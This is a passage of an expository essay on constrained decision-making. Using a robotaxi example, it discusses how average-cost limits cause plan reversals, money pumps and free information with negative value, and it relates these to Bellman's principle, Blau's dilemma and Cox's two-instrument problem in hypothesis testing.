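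The example also assumes that fees reduce reward and add no cost. Bold on heads uses up the whole limit, so a first fee that added any cost would make the new plan infeasible, and the agent would refuse it. Finally, the agent does what looks best at each point without considering what it will do later, which Lotito calls myopic choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether a money pump proves irrationality, but the taxi's owner has a practical reason to prevent one.

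### Haviv's example

The change of mind can also go the other way. Suppose tails gives Breach and heads gives a choice between Edge and Safe. As in the test-drive example, planning Edge would exceed the limit, so the agent plans Safe. After heads, the agent applies the limit afresh. Edge's cost of 1 is within it and its reward is higher than Safe's, so the agent takes Edge. The taxi then averages 1.5 stops a day, so applying the limit afresh is too lenient here, whereas it was too strict in the first example.

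Haviv, in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), gave an example of this kind, which Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce with its numbers. Some states are bad, and the expected share of time in them must be at most 12.5%. Half of all runs enter a group of states that they never leave, where the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. The other half reach a state y, where the agent chooses between two actions:

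- Action a leads to $10 a step and little enough time in bad states to keep the overall average within the limit.
- Action b leads to $20 a step and 10% of the time in bad states.

Viewed from the start, choosing b at y gives an average of 15% (half of 20% plus half of 10%). This exceeds the limit, so the best policy chooses a at y. But an agent that started at y would choose b, because 10% is within the limit and b yields twice as much as a.

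This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, which most MDP planning methods rely on. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal from any state the policy can reach. A planner can then work backwards, using the best action at the last step to find the best action one step earlier. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) uses a similar condition, defining a policy as time-consistent if, at every stage, the rest of it is optimal given the history so far.

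### Foreseeing the later choice

An agent can avoid the money pump by predicting what it will do after the toss, rejecting any plan it knows it won't follow, and picking the best of the rest. The economist Robert Strotz described this strategy in 1956 as consistent planning, and Peter Hammond later named it sophisticated choice.

Lotito retells Hammond's example of someone considering an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, but they know that once they start they won't want to stop. A myopic person starts and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person sees that the only options are addiction and never starting, and so doesn't start.

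A sophisticated taxi knows that after heads it will pay to return to Safe. It therefore refuses the first trade, since accepting would leave it with an average of 0.35 instead of 0.5. Refusing avoids the fees but gives up Bold on heads, which would have earned 1.5. The taxi would pay up to 1 to fix its choice before the toss.

In the example with Breach, foresight doesn't even keep the agent within the overall limit. The agent can foresee that it will take Edge after heads and that the average will then be 1.5 stops. But if it can't bind itself, it has no feasible plan that it would follow.

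### Holding to the original plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different response, called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose something else when evaluating its options afresh. After heads, a resolute taxi takes Bold and refuses to pay for Safe. In the example with Breach, it takes Safe after heads and stays within the overall limit. It never needs to give up reward to guard against its own later choices.

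The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on something that can no longer happen. Two taxis with the same objective may face the same day, but the one that was certain to go out takes Safe, while the one that had a 50% chance of staying in the garage takes Bold.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defends this kind of dependence. He argues that a risk the agent has borne remains relevant even if it didn't come about. The agent's preferences after the toss should therefore come from its original ranking, with the other branch left in place. After heads, the taxi should still compare an equal mixture of Bold and Idle with an equal mixture of Safe and Idle, so it still prefers Bold. Lotito describes this solution as similar to McClennen's but formally different. McClennen's agent overrides its fresh evaluation, whereas Machina's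 agent never changes its preference.

For a constrained agent, the strength of Machina's argument depends on the purpose of the average. If the coin is tossed every morning, the tails days occur and these idle days offset the days with two stops, so the taxi makes about 100 stops over 100 days. If the coin is tossed only once and lands heads, the taxi makes two stops and no idle day offsets them. An owner who set the limit to protect the people on the road that day has little reason to count a day in the garage that never happened.

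### Carrying the budget forward

A third option is to let the limit change with the news. The agent tracks how much expected cost it may still incur and treats this remaining budget as part of its state. In the coin example, the budget is 1 before the toss, 2 after heads and 0 after tails. After heads, Bold is within the budget, so the agent keeps to its plan and has no reason to pay for Safe. It doesn't need to remember how the coin landed, because the budget already accounts for it.

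To meet the overall limit, the agent's current budget must be at least the cost it is about to incur plus the probability-weighted average of its next budgets. Before the toss, this sum is 0 + ½·2 + ½·0 = 1.

Chong and colleagues prove a version of this for long-run averages. Under certain optimality conditions, a policy that is best from the start remains best at every state it can reach, provided that the limit there is adjusted for the other branches. This is a modified form of Bellman's principle. The adjusted limit is the same as the effective limit for mixtures, with p as the probability of reaching the state. In Haviv's example, the adjusted limit at y is 12.5% + (12.5% − 20%) = 5%, which rules out b.

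Chong and colleagues also admit that Haviv might not be satisfied, since the limit at y still depends on states the agent can no longer enter. Their own example illustrates his complaint. Someone has a tiny chance of winning the lottery and must keep the expected share of time they are broke to at most 30%. If they lose, they will be broke 40% of the time if they buy a yacht and 20% if they don't. They don't buy it, which leaves 10 percentage points of the limit unused, and the adjusted limit gives all of that to the unlikely winner. If the chance of winning is 1%, the winner's limit is 30% + 99 × 10%, or 1,020%, so it doesn't constrain them. Chong and colleagues find that squandering the winnings is optimal whenever the chance of winning is below 1 in 11. This is because winning is so unlikely that whatever happens afterwards barely affects the average, not because of the money.

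A changing budget can thus make a constrained agent consistent while permitting almost anything on a rare branch. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* has a related result for risk-averse agents. If no other policy is uniformly better than a given one, one can construct later risk measures that make that policy time consistent. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that the later standards are good.

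### What the budget has to track

Recent work on constrained MDPs often adds a budget to the state, but these budgets don't all work the same way. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) lets the new budget depend on the current state, the action, the next state and the old budget. Because it can depend on the next state, the budget can become 2 after heads and 0 after tails.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a simpler rule for multi-turn AI agents. It subtracts the cost of each action from the remaining budget and writes the result into the text the agent sees. This works for a budget that each run has to meet, but it wouldn't reproduce the taxi's overall limit. The taxi spends nothing before the toss, so it would still have a budget of 1 on both branches.

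The same distinction matters for a limit on the probability of overspending. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that a limit fixed at the start isn't time consistent, and that planners can't work backwards step by step unless they add the accumulated cost to the state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves that planners can compute the probability of future failure step by step if they add the remaining budget to the state. That probability depends only on the state, the remaining budget and the time, provided the policy does too.

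An agent that can compute the probability must still decide how much of it to allow on each branch. Suppose the taxi may exceed one stop on at most half of all days. The plan to choose Bold on heads meets this limit before the toss. After heads, Bold is certain to exceed one stop, even though the taxi hasn't made any stops yet. An agent that applies the 50% limit again at that point will abandon its plan, even if it tracks its stops. To keep to the plan, it must also carry forward the allowed probability, which is 100% after heads and 0 after tails.

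A larger state also makes planning harder. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) studies agents that must meet their limit under every plausible model of the environment. When the state includes a budget variable, some optimal policy depends only on the enlarged state, but the computation grows with the size of that state, and each extra limit adds another number to track.

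### Limits that apply on every branch

Haviv preferred to change the constraint so that every run must meet the limit, apart from runs with zero probability. A policy that meets this requirement at the start also meets it at every state it reaches, so the lottery winner can no longer squander everything.

*Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) considers a similar requirement for discounted totals and shows how to restate the problem as an ordinary MDP, which a planner can solve by working backwards. The agent only needs to track how much of the limit it has used so far, because a low total on one branch can't offset a high total on another. For the taxi, a limit of one stop on every day rules out Bold both before and after the toss, so the agent plans Safe and keeps to it.

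No policy is feasible under Haviv's requirement in his example, because half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues respond that a constraint should apply only to the consequences of the agent's decisions. They would limit time in bad states only within the groups of states that the agent can choose between at y, and the agent would then choose b. This makes sense if the limit is a standard for the agent's conduct. It doesn't help someone who needs the total to stay below 12.5%, because choosing b raises the total to 15%.

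In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) keep the limit on expected cost but apply it to the rest of the run after every history that can occur. In one of their examples, a robot that has reached a narrow passage near people must have an acceptable collision risk from that point on, even if its average risk measured from deployment was low. Under this rule, the taxi can't plan Bold on heads, and it never pays the first fee. It earns 0.5 instead of 1.5, or 1 if it may randomise after heads.

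An agent under this rule may need to remember where it has been. In an example from the paper, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state. There the agent can do nothing or take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on remaining cost is 0 in the first starting state and 1 everywhere else. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the action, because doing so would break the limit for runs that began in the first state. A policy with memory can take it when the run began in the second state, and so earns γ/2 on average, where γ is the discount factor.

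Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best policy without memory is NP-hard. If the policy can use memory, they can efficiently compute one that comes within any chosen margin of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most another chosen margin. Their method gives the agent a target for its remaining reward and cost. At each step, the agent splits this target into separate targets for each possible next state. It then needs to remember only its current target, much like the budget in the taxi example.

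Their example also shows that limits at every step don't guarantee that an agent will keep to its plan. An agent that started in the third state would act, because the limit there is 1. An agent that arrived there from the first starting state has planned to do nothing, but if it solved the problem again on arrival, it would act and break the limit that applied a step earlier. Similarly, a taxi with a limit of one stop would make that stop in the morning and then, if it solved the problem again in the afternoon, make another.

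### How much independence does planning need?

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show that an agent needs only part of the independence axiom to have plans it can keep. They call this part consistency. If the agent weakly prefers A to B, it must weakly prefer pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C. Full independence also requires the converse. Under consistency alone, mixing both options with C can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

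The setting has finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps, and the policy can use the whole history. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, some deterministic policy is best from the start and after every history that can occur. The proof works backwards from the last step. Consistency ensures that replacing what happens on one branch with something at least as good never makes the whole plan worse, so a planner can improve each branch separately.

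Complete and transitive preferences aren't enough to ensure that an agent keeps to its plan. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent that wants to take a particular action as often as possible if the run is certain to begin in a specific way, and as rarely as possible otherwise. At the start, the agent can't be certain that the run will begin that way, so it plans to avoid the action. If the run does begin that way, the agent then wants to take the action, so no policy is best both at the start and at that later point.

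Some constrained preferences do satisfy consistency. In another of the paper's examples, a zero-tolerance constraint, the agent ranks lotteries with no chance of an unacceptable event by expected utility. It places all other lotteries below these and ranks them only by the probability of the event. (The formula needs a negative constant to produce this ranking, which the paper doesn't state.) These preferences violate full independence, because mixing the same risk into two safe lotteries of different value leaves the agent indifferent between the results. But mixing never reverses a preference, so the agent still has an optimal policy that it can follow to the end, even though no single reward can express its preferences.

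A limit with some slack also violates the weaker condition, because mixing in Idle reverses the taxi's preference between Safe and Bold rather than producing a tie. Replacing Bold with Safe on heads improves that branch by the taxi's own ranking but makes the whole plan worse. Before the toss, the only best plan is to take Bold on heads. After heads, Bold is infeasible, so no policy is best both before and after the toss.

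## Can information make a constrained agent worse off?

Free and accurate information can lower the expected reward of a constrained agent that reapplies its limit after each signal, because a signal can make the agent drop a good plan. Under standard assumptions, such information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it, and the proof relies on the independence axiom.

### Why free information can't hurt an expected utility maximiser

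In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse may know only that the champion jockey will ride it, yet can still work out a probability that is correct given that fact. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer's question in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces forerunners of it in work by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

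Suppose an agent has to choose one act, and can first observe a free signal that takes the value eₖ with probability qₖ. Write U(a | eₖ) for the expected utility of act a given that signal. The agent's expected utility is

without the signal: maxₐ Σₖ qₖ U(a | eₖ)

with the signal: Σₖ qₖ maxₐ U(a | eₖ).

As Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, the two lines differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. With the signal, the agent can pick the best act for each case, which is at least as good as using a single act for every case. The signal is worth nothing only if the same act is best whatever the signal turns out to be.

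The proof also works without utilities, which makes it easier to see where independence is used. Consider an agent who plans to take the best uninformed act whatever the signal, and suppose a different act is better after e₁. Switching to that act after e₁ leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The rest of the plan is therefore the common third lottery in the independence axiom, so the switch can't make the plan worse. Repeating this for every signal produces the informed plan, which by transitivity is at least as good as the original. The argument needs only the part of independence that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency.

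Skyrms notes that the proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will update its probabilities in the standard way and then choose the best act. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure of how it will update can be rationally required to refuse free information. Another assumption Skyrms lists is that observing leaves the agent with the same acts as before. He illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A constrained agent can lose an act simply by learning something, because the new information may put that act over the limit.

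### Ice on the bridge

Suppose the taxi can reach its customers by a bridge, which is icy on 10% of mornings, or by a detour. Taking the bridge earns 10 but leads to a skid whenever it is icy. Taking the detour earns 1 and never leads to a skid. The chance of a skid must be at most 10%, and for now the agent can't randomise.

If the agent knows nothing about the morning's ice, it faces a 10% chance of skidding on the bridge. This is just within the limit, so the agent takes the bridge and earns 10.

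Now suppose the taxi has a free sensor that always shows correctly whether there is ice, and the 10% limit applies again after each reading. On the 90% of mornings without ice, the agent takes the bridge. On the other 10%, it would be certain to skid on the bridge, so it has to take the detour. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, which is 0.9 lower than without the sensor.

A less sensitive sensor detects the ice on only half of the icy mornings and never raises a false alarm. It shows ice on 5% of mornings, when the agent takes the detour. On the other 95%, the chance of ice is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so the agent takes the bridge. The agent earns 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55 on average, so this sensor is worth −0.45. The agent would give up 0.45 to avoid this sensor and twice as much to avoid the better one.

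Randomising reduces the loss but does not remove it. After a reading of ice, the agent could still take the bridge one time in ten. It would then earn 9.19 with the perfect sensor and 9.595 with the cheaper one, both less than 10.

When the agent plans to take the bridge every morning, the clear mornings raise the effective limit on skid risk for icy mornings to 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1, so even a certain skid is allowed. Once the sensor shows ice, the clear mornings no longer count and the limit returns to 0.1, which produces the familiar reversal.

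The cheaper sensor reduces skids from 10% of mornings to 5%, and the perfect one eliminates them. The constrained agent gives this improvement no weight because a 10% chance of a skid was already acceptable.

### Declining to look

In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, Wakker (1988) argues that any agent that violates independence will turn down free information in some situation. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers pB + (1−p)C to pA + (1−p)C. Before it chooses, someone offers to tell it whether it will get C. If the agent accepts and learns that it won't get C, it will pick A, so accepting amounts to choosing pA + (1−p)C. If it refuses, it can choose pB + (1−p)C, which it prefers, so it refuses.

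The taxi can be worse off if it sees the coin toss that decides whether it spends the day in the garage or on the road. If it has to choose before it sees the coin, it picks Bold and can't change its choice later. Not looking gives it this commitment without giving anything up, when it would otherwise have given up as much as 1 to get it.

One objection to Wakker's argument is that it implicitly assumes dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent approves in advance of the choices it will make later. He replies that the agent only has to foresee its later choice and may well wish it could choose differently. The reply is good, but the argument still assumes that the agent will choose afresh between A and B when the news arrives. A resolute agent would take B as planned, so it has no reason to avoid the news.

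Wakker also stipulates that the information costs nothing and doesn't change the agent's desires, and that the agent neither likes nor dislikes analysing its choices. He admits that these conditions can make his defence of independence look circular, since one could answer any violation of the axiom by saying that a condition had failed.

### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers met the same problem in the 1970s in chance-constrained programming, a method for planning under uncertainty. The planner chooses quantities, such as how much to produce, when some numbers in the problem are random, and the choice must meet the constraints with at least a given probability.

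Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which

0 > EVSI > EVPI.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much the expected result improves if the planner learns every random number before deciding. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the same measure when the planner learns only part of the truth. In Blau's ordering, perfect information is worth less than sample information, and both are worth less than no information. The sensors follow the same order, with 0 for no information, −0.45 for partial information and −0.9 for perfect information.

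Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) split the dilemma into two parts: perfect information was worth less than sample information, and both had negative value. They also complained that Blau hinted at broad conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them.

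The two parts can come apart. The table gives the taxi's expected reward, without randomising, when the limit applies after each reading.

| Limit on the chance of a skid | No sensor | Cheaper sensor | Perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 8% | 1 | 9.55 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.55 | 9.1 |

With a 5% limit, information behaves normally. The cheaper sensor is useless because the chance of ice after a clear reading is 5.3%, which exceeds the limit, and the perfect sensor is worth 8.1. At 8%, both sensors are valuable, but the cheaper one is worth more because its clear readings let the taxi use the bridge on the icy mornings it misses. Both parts of the dilemma hold only at 10%. Raising the limit from just under 10% to 10% lowers the value of the perfect sensor from 8.1 to −0.9.

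Information never harms an agent under a zero-tolerance constraint. If a plan has no chance of a skid before a signal arrives, it still has none after any signal that can occur, so the agent can always keep following the plan.

### Can a utility function stand in for the constraint?

If a chance-constrained problem were equivalent to an ordinary expected-utility problem, Good's theorem would apply and Blau's ordering couldn't arise. Much of the later exchange was about whether the two problems are equivalent.

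Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can correct a bad outcome afterwards at a cost. Building on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, they argued that much of the practical usefulness is lost in moving between the two methods. They reviewed published applications and found little sign that people used chance constraints with enough care. They concluded that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and has limited value for computation.

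*Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (Jagannathan, 1985) considers a planner who doesn't know one of the parameters of a probability distribution but can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan calculated the value of the sample for problems with recourse and obtained similar results for chance-constrained problems. He used a utility function for the chance-constrained problems, and under it the information did not make the planner worse off.

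LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that Jagannathan's utility problem isn't equivalent to his original chance-constrained problem, so the utility problem's good behaviour doesn't refute examples like Blau's. According to Jagannathan's *Response* (1987), LaValle had claimed that the utility function must be linear in one of its inputs, but had based this claim on a result he misstated. Jagannathan gave a counterexample.

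In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau (1987) then reexamined the equivalence and the odd values of information. He used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

The icy bridge shows why equivalence is hard to achieve. Suppose a second taxi has no limit but loses 20 for every skid. Without a sensor, taking the bridge scores 10 − 2 = 8, so this taxi takes it. With either sensor, it takes the detour when the sensor shows ice and the bridge otherwise. It drives like the taxi with the 10% limit in all three situations, but its score rises from 8 without a sensor to 8.55 with the cheaper sensor and 9.1 with the perfect one.

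| | Value of the cheaper sensor | Value of the perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a 10% limit after each reading | −0.45 | −0.9 |
| Taxi that loses 20 per skid | 0.55 | 1.1 |

For any penalty between 9 and 90, the two taxis drive the same way but make different choices about whether to install a sensor. A utility function can therefore match every driving decision and still assign the wrong value to information.

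This supports LaValle's conclusion, even if Jagannathan was right about the mistake in LaValle's argument. No single score that reproduces the taxi's constrained preference can be an average over outcomes, so Good's proof doesn't apply to it.

LaValle and Jagannathan were arguing about whether a constrained problem is equivalent to a utility problem. The taxi's loss, however, comes from applying the limit again after each reading, and changing that step removes the loss without appealing to utility.

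### One limit for the whole plan

If the 10% limit applies only once, to the whole plan, the agent can decide to take the bridge whatever the sensor shows. This plan has a 10% chance of a skid and earns 10, just as it did without a sensor, so the sensor does no harm. More generally, a free signal can't make the agent worse off under an overall limit on expected cost, because a plan that ignores the signal produces the same lottery as having no signal and so still meets the limit.

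The drawback is that on icy mornings the agent now drives onto the bridge knowing that the taxi will skid. The skids happen on the same mornings as before, but the owner can no longer say that nobody knew about the ice. This difference does not change the expected reward or the expected cost, although it may matter a great deal to a passenger or a court.

A lower overall limit makes the difference starker. Suppose the limit is 5% and the agent may randomise. Without a sensor, it takes the bridge on half of all mornings and earns 5.5. With the cheaper sensor, it takes the bridge whenever the reading is clear and earns 9.55. The taxi skids on the 5% of mornings when the sensor misses the ice.

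The perfect sensor also gives 9.55. The agent takes the bridge on every clear morning and on half of the icy ones, which again uses up the whole 5%. Upgrading the sensor adds no reward and prevents no skids, but skids that used to be accidental now happen because the agent knowingly takes an icy bridge.

If the 5% limit applied after each reading instead, an agent with the perfect sensor could take the bridge on only one icy morning in twenty. It would earn 9.145, and the taxi would skid on 0.5% of mornings instead of 5%. An owner who cares about skids in their own right would probably find this trade-off worthwhile.

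### Options that change with the signal

Information can make an agent worse off even if its preferences are ordinary. *The Value of Information* (Sulganik and Zilcha, 1996) studies agents who maximise expected utility but whose available actions depend on what they learn. For example, a manager who receives news about the firm's prospects may no longer be free to trade its shares, because many countries prohibit insider trading.

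One source of information is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first produces the second. David Blackwell proved in 1953 that this condition holds exactly when every expected utility maximiser finds the first source at least as valuable, provided that the same actions are available whatever the signal.

Without that proviso, better information can make the agent worse off even if it leaves them with more actions after every signal. In an example adapted from Sulganik and Zilcha, rain and sun are equally likely, and a market seller may bring only umbrellas after a forecast of sun and only sunscreen after a forecast of rain. Umbrellas sell only in the rain, and sunscreen only in the sun. A seller with a perfect forecast never sells anything, while one whose forecast is no better than a coin toss has the right stock half the time. If the first seller may also bring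 a product that nobody buys, they have more options than the second after every forecast and still earn nothing.

Sulganik and Zilcha also prove that more information never makes an agent worse off if every action available after a vague signal is also available after each precise signal that could have produced it. A vague signal here is a precise one with noise added.

The condition accounts for the taxi's results under limits that apply after each reading:

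- At 10%, the taxi may use the bridge when it has no sensor but not after a reading of ice. The condition fails, and both sensors do harm.
- At 8%, the taxi may not use the bridge without a sensor, so either sensor can only add options, and both help. But a clear reading from the cheaper sensor allows the bridge on some mornings when the perfect sensor would show ice. The condition fails between the two sensors, and the perfect one is worth less.
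- At 5%, the cheaper sensor never makes the bridge available, so replacing it with the perfect one takes nothing away.

An overall limit doesn't fit this framework because it doesn't fix which actions are permitted for each reading. Whether the taxi may take the bridge on an icy morning depends on what it plans for the other mornings.

Wakker would take the taxi's refusal of a free sensor as a sign that its preferences violate independence. In Sulganik and Zilcha's terms, the taxi could have an ordinary preference for more reward but be subject to a rule that leaves it fewer options after bad news. The refusal fits both descriptions equally well.

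## Where does the same reversal appear in practice?

Scientists and AI developers both use constrained objectives that can reverse a preference in this way. Many scientists choose the statistical test most likely to detect a real effect among those with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. Some developers train language models to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. Both limits apply to an average, so fewer false positives or less harm in some situations allows more in others.

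### Size and power

A statistical test decides whether to reject a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect, in favour of an alternative. The test's size is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Under the theory that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, a scientist sets a maximum size, often 0.05 by convention, and picks the most powerful test within that limit.

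Size therefore works like expected cost, and power like expected reward. They are probabilities under different hypotheses, but when the scientist picks a test at random, the overall size and power are the probability-weighted averages of the individual tests' sizes and powers.

Suppose a single measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. The best tests reject the null hypothesis when the measurement exceeds a cutoff. A cutoff of 1.645 gives a size of 0.05 and a power of 0.26, and a cutoff of 1.28 gives a size of 0.10 and a power of 0.39. The 0.05 rule ranks the first test above the second because the second test's size exceeds 0.05.

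*Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles* (Wakker, 1999) shows that this preference reverses if the instrument has a 50% chance of being broken. A broken instrument always reads 0, and neither test rejects at 0, so the size and power of both tests are halved. The higher cutoff now has a size of 0.025 and a power of 0.13. The lower cutoff has a size of 0.05, which is within the limit, and a power of 0.195, so the rule now selects it.

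The broken instrument plays the same role as the taxi's broken charger. It gives no information about the mean, but the possibility of a broken instrument changes how the scientist should interpret readings from a working one.

### Cox's two instruments

*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) describes a case with two working instruments, one much more precise than the other. The scientist uses one chosen at random, for example by a coin flip, and knows which one it is.

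Suppose the coin is fair, the hypotheses are still a mean of 0 and a mean of 1, and the instruments have standard deviations of 0.25 and 1. The scientist can use a test of size 0.05 on whichever instrument the coin picks, or use a different size for each instrument so that the two average 0.05.

| Size on the precise instrument | Size on the noisy instrument | Power on the precise instrument | Power on the noisy instrument | Average size | Average power |
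|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.991 | 0.260 | 0.05 | 0.625 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.974 | 0.343 | 0.05 | 0.658 |

The second pair of tests has more power overall for the same average size, so a scientist who applies the 0.05 rule to the whole procedure would choose it. But a scientist who applies the rule to each instrument separately would choose a size of 0.05 on both. On the precise instrument, sizes of 0.02 and 0.05 are both allowed, and 0.05 has more power. On the noisy one, a size of 0.08 exceeds the limit.

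This violates independence. If the scientist replaces each test with a less preferred one, the axiom requires each replacement to make the whole procedure worse. The first replacement does, because reducing the size on the precise instrument from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the average power from 0.625 to 0.617. But the second replacement raises the size on the noisy instrument from 0.05 to 0.08, which increases the average power to 0.658. The 0.02 test on the precise instrument is the third option here, and it raises the effective limit on the noisy instrument to 0.05 + (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.08.

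The gain arises because extra size adds more power on the noisy instrument than on the precise one. At a size of 0.05, a small increase in size raises power by about 3.1 times that increase on the noisy instrument, but by only 0.24 times on the precise one, which already detects almost everything. The scientist can raise average power by moving size from the precise instrument to the noisy one until these two rates are equal. Both rates are about 2.4 when the size is about 0.013 on the precise instrument and 0.087 on the noisy one, and the average power is then 0.661.

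That common rate is the multiplier for this problem. A scientist who treated each unit of size as being as bad as losing 2.4 units of power would choose the same two tests whether or not a coin had picked the instrument, and so would satisfy independence. They would have to accept a false-positive rate of nearly 9% whenever they used the noisy instrument.

Cox's own example is more extreme. His precise instrument is so accurate that the best overall procedure sets its cutoff at five standard deviations, where false positives almost never happen. This leaves nearly all of the false-positive allowance for the noisy instrument, whose false-positive rate rises to almost 10%.

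### After the coin has landed

Cox thought the overall procedure was acceptable for following a rule with certain long-run properties, although he doubted those properties were sensible to ask for. He rejected it as a way to say what the data show. Someone with a measurement from the noisy instrument would have to treat it as stronger evidence than usual because they might have used a better instrument, and he considered that possibility irrelevant.

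In *66 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2024), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses the example and quotes a complaint that she and Cox made in 2010. They objected that a scientist lucky enough to get the precise instrument gives up some information to rescue one who got the noisy instrument. In the example above, the lucky scientist's power falls from 0.991 to 0.974, and the unlucky one's rises from 0.260 to 0.343.

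Cox's remedy is the weak conditionality principle, under which a scientist who knows which instrument produced the data should judge the result by how that instrument behaves and ignore the other. In the terms used for the taxi, this replaces an overall limit with a conditional one. Mayo notes that the statistician Erich Lehmann also put this principle ahead of average power in science, but allowed that average behaviour may matter when a factory samples a batch to decide whether to accept it. The distinction makes sense because the factory's false alarms and missed defects add up over many batches, whereas a scientist usually wants to know what one experiment shows.

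In Wakker's account, Neyman and Pearson's theory works like resolute choice, because it requires the scientist to choose a procedure before seeing the data and keep to it. In practice, he argues, scientists look at the data first and then choose a test, often one that rejects the null hypothesis. They ignore possibilities that didn't occur, as Cox recommends, but the error rates they report are no longer correct, because those rates depend on what they would have done with other data. Wakker attributes this conflict to the theory's use of size and power as criteria. A cutoff based on how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other would be the same whether or not the instrument might have been broken.

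### Measuring the sure loss

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane turned testing at a fixed size into a set of bets that together always lose. They wrote *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* to separate slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones, according to its abstract. They work through a numerical example in *Measures of incoherence* (2002).

They count each wrong conclusion as a loss of 1. They infer that a statistician who prefers one test to another would accept a bet that pays the difference between the tests' error probabilities. The hypotheses are again a mean of 0 and a mean of 1, and the statistician always prefers the test of size 0.05.

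- With a standard deviation of 1, the statistician prefers the 0.05 test to the 0.10 test. The bet wins 0.05 if the mean is 0, because there are fewer false positives, and loses about 0.13 if the mean is 1, because the test misses more real effects.
- With a standard deviation of 2, the statistician prefers the 0.05 test to the 0.01 test. This bet loses 0.04 if the mean is 0 and wins about 0.092 if the mean is 1.

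The opponent then chooses the stakes, multiplying the first bet by about 5.6 and the second by about 7.6.

| | If the mean is 0 | If the mean is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +0.2783 | −0.7217 |
| Second bet | −0.3025 | +0.6975 |
| Total | −0.0242 | −0.0242 |

The statistician loses 0.0242 whichever hypothesis is true. Since doubling the stakes would double this loss, Schervish and colleagues divide it by the sum of the most the statistician could lose on each bet, 0.7217 + 0.3025. The result, 0.0236, is the rate of incoherence for these two bets. Comparing the 0.05 tests with better-chosen alternatives raises the rate to as much as 0.083.

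The bets work because the 0.05 rule implies different beliefs in the two situations. With a standard deviation of 1, the rule minimises the expected number of errors only for someone who thinks the null hypothesis has a 76% chance of being true. With a standard deviation of 2, that chance has to be 67%. The quality of the instrument doesn't provide evidence about the mean, so a single set of beliefs can't justify both tests.

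The maximum rate depends only on the gap between these two probabilities. For the precise instrument in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the implied probability is only 19%. Pairing it with the noisy instrument gives a maximum rate of about 0.36 by Schervish and colleagues' formula. Fixed-level testing is therefore only slightly incoherent for instruments of similar quality and much more so for very different ones. Dividing the loss by a different quantity would change the rate, and Schervish and colleagues consider six possible divisors without settling on one.

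### Bets that no laboratory makes

Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, argues that this result shouldn't persuade a scientist who doesn't already accept the Bayesian view that beliefs should follow the laws of probability. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that is sure to lose.) He objects that a bookmaker can multiply the stakes of a bet by 5.6, but nothing in a laboratory corresponds to preferring one test to another 5.6 times as much. Repeating a test on the same data adds nothing, and nobody can run a test a fractional number of times.

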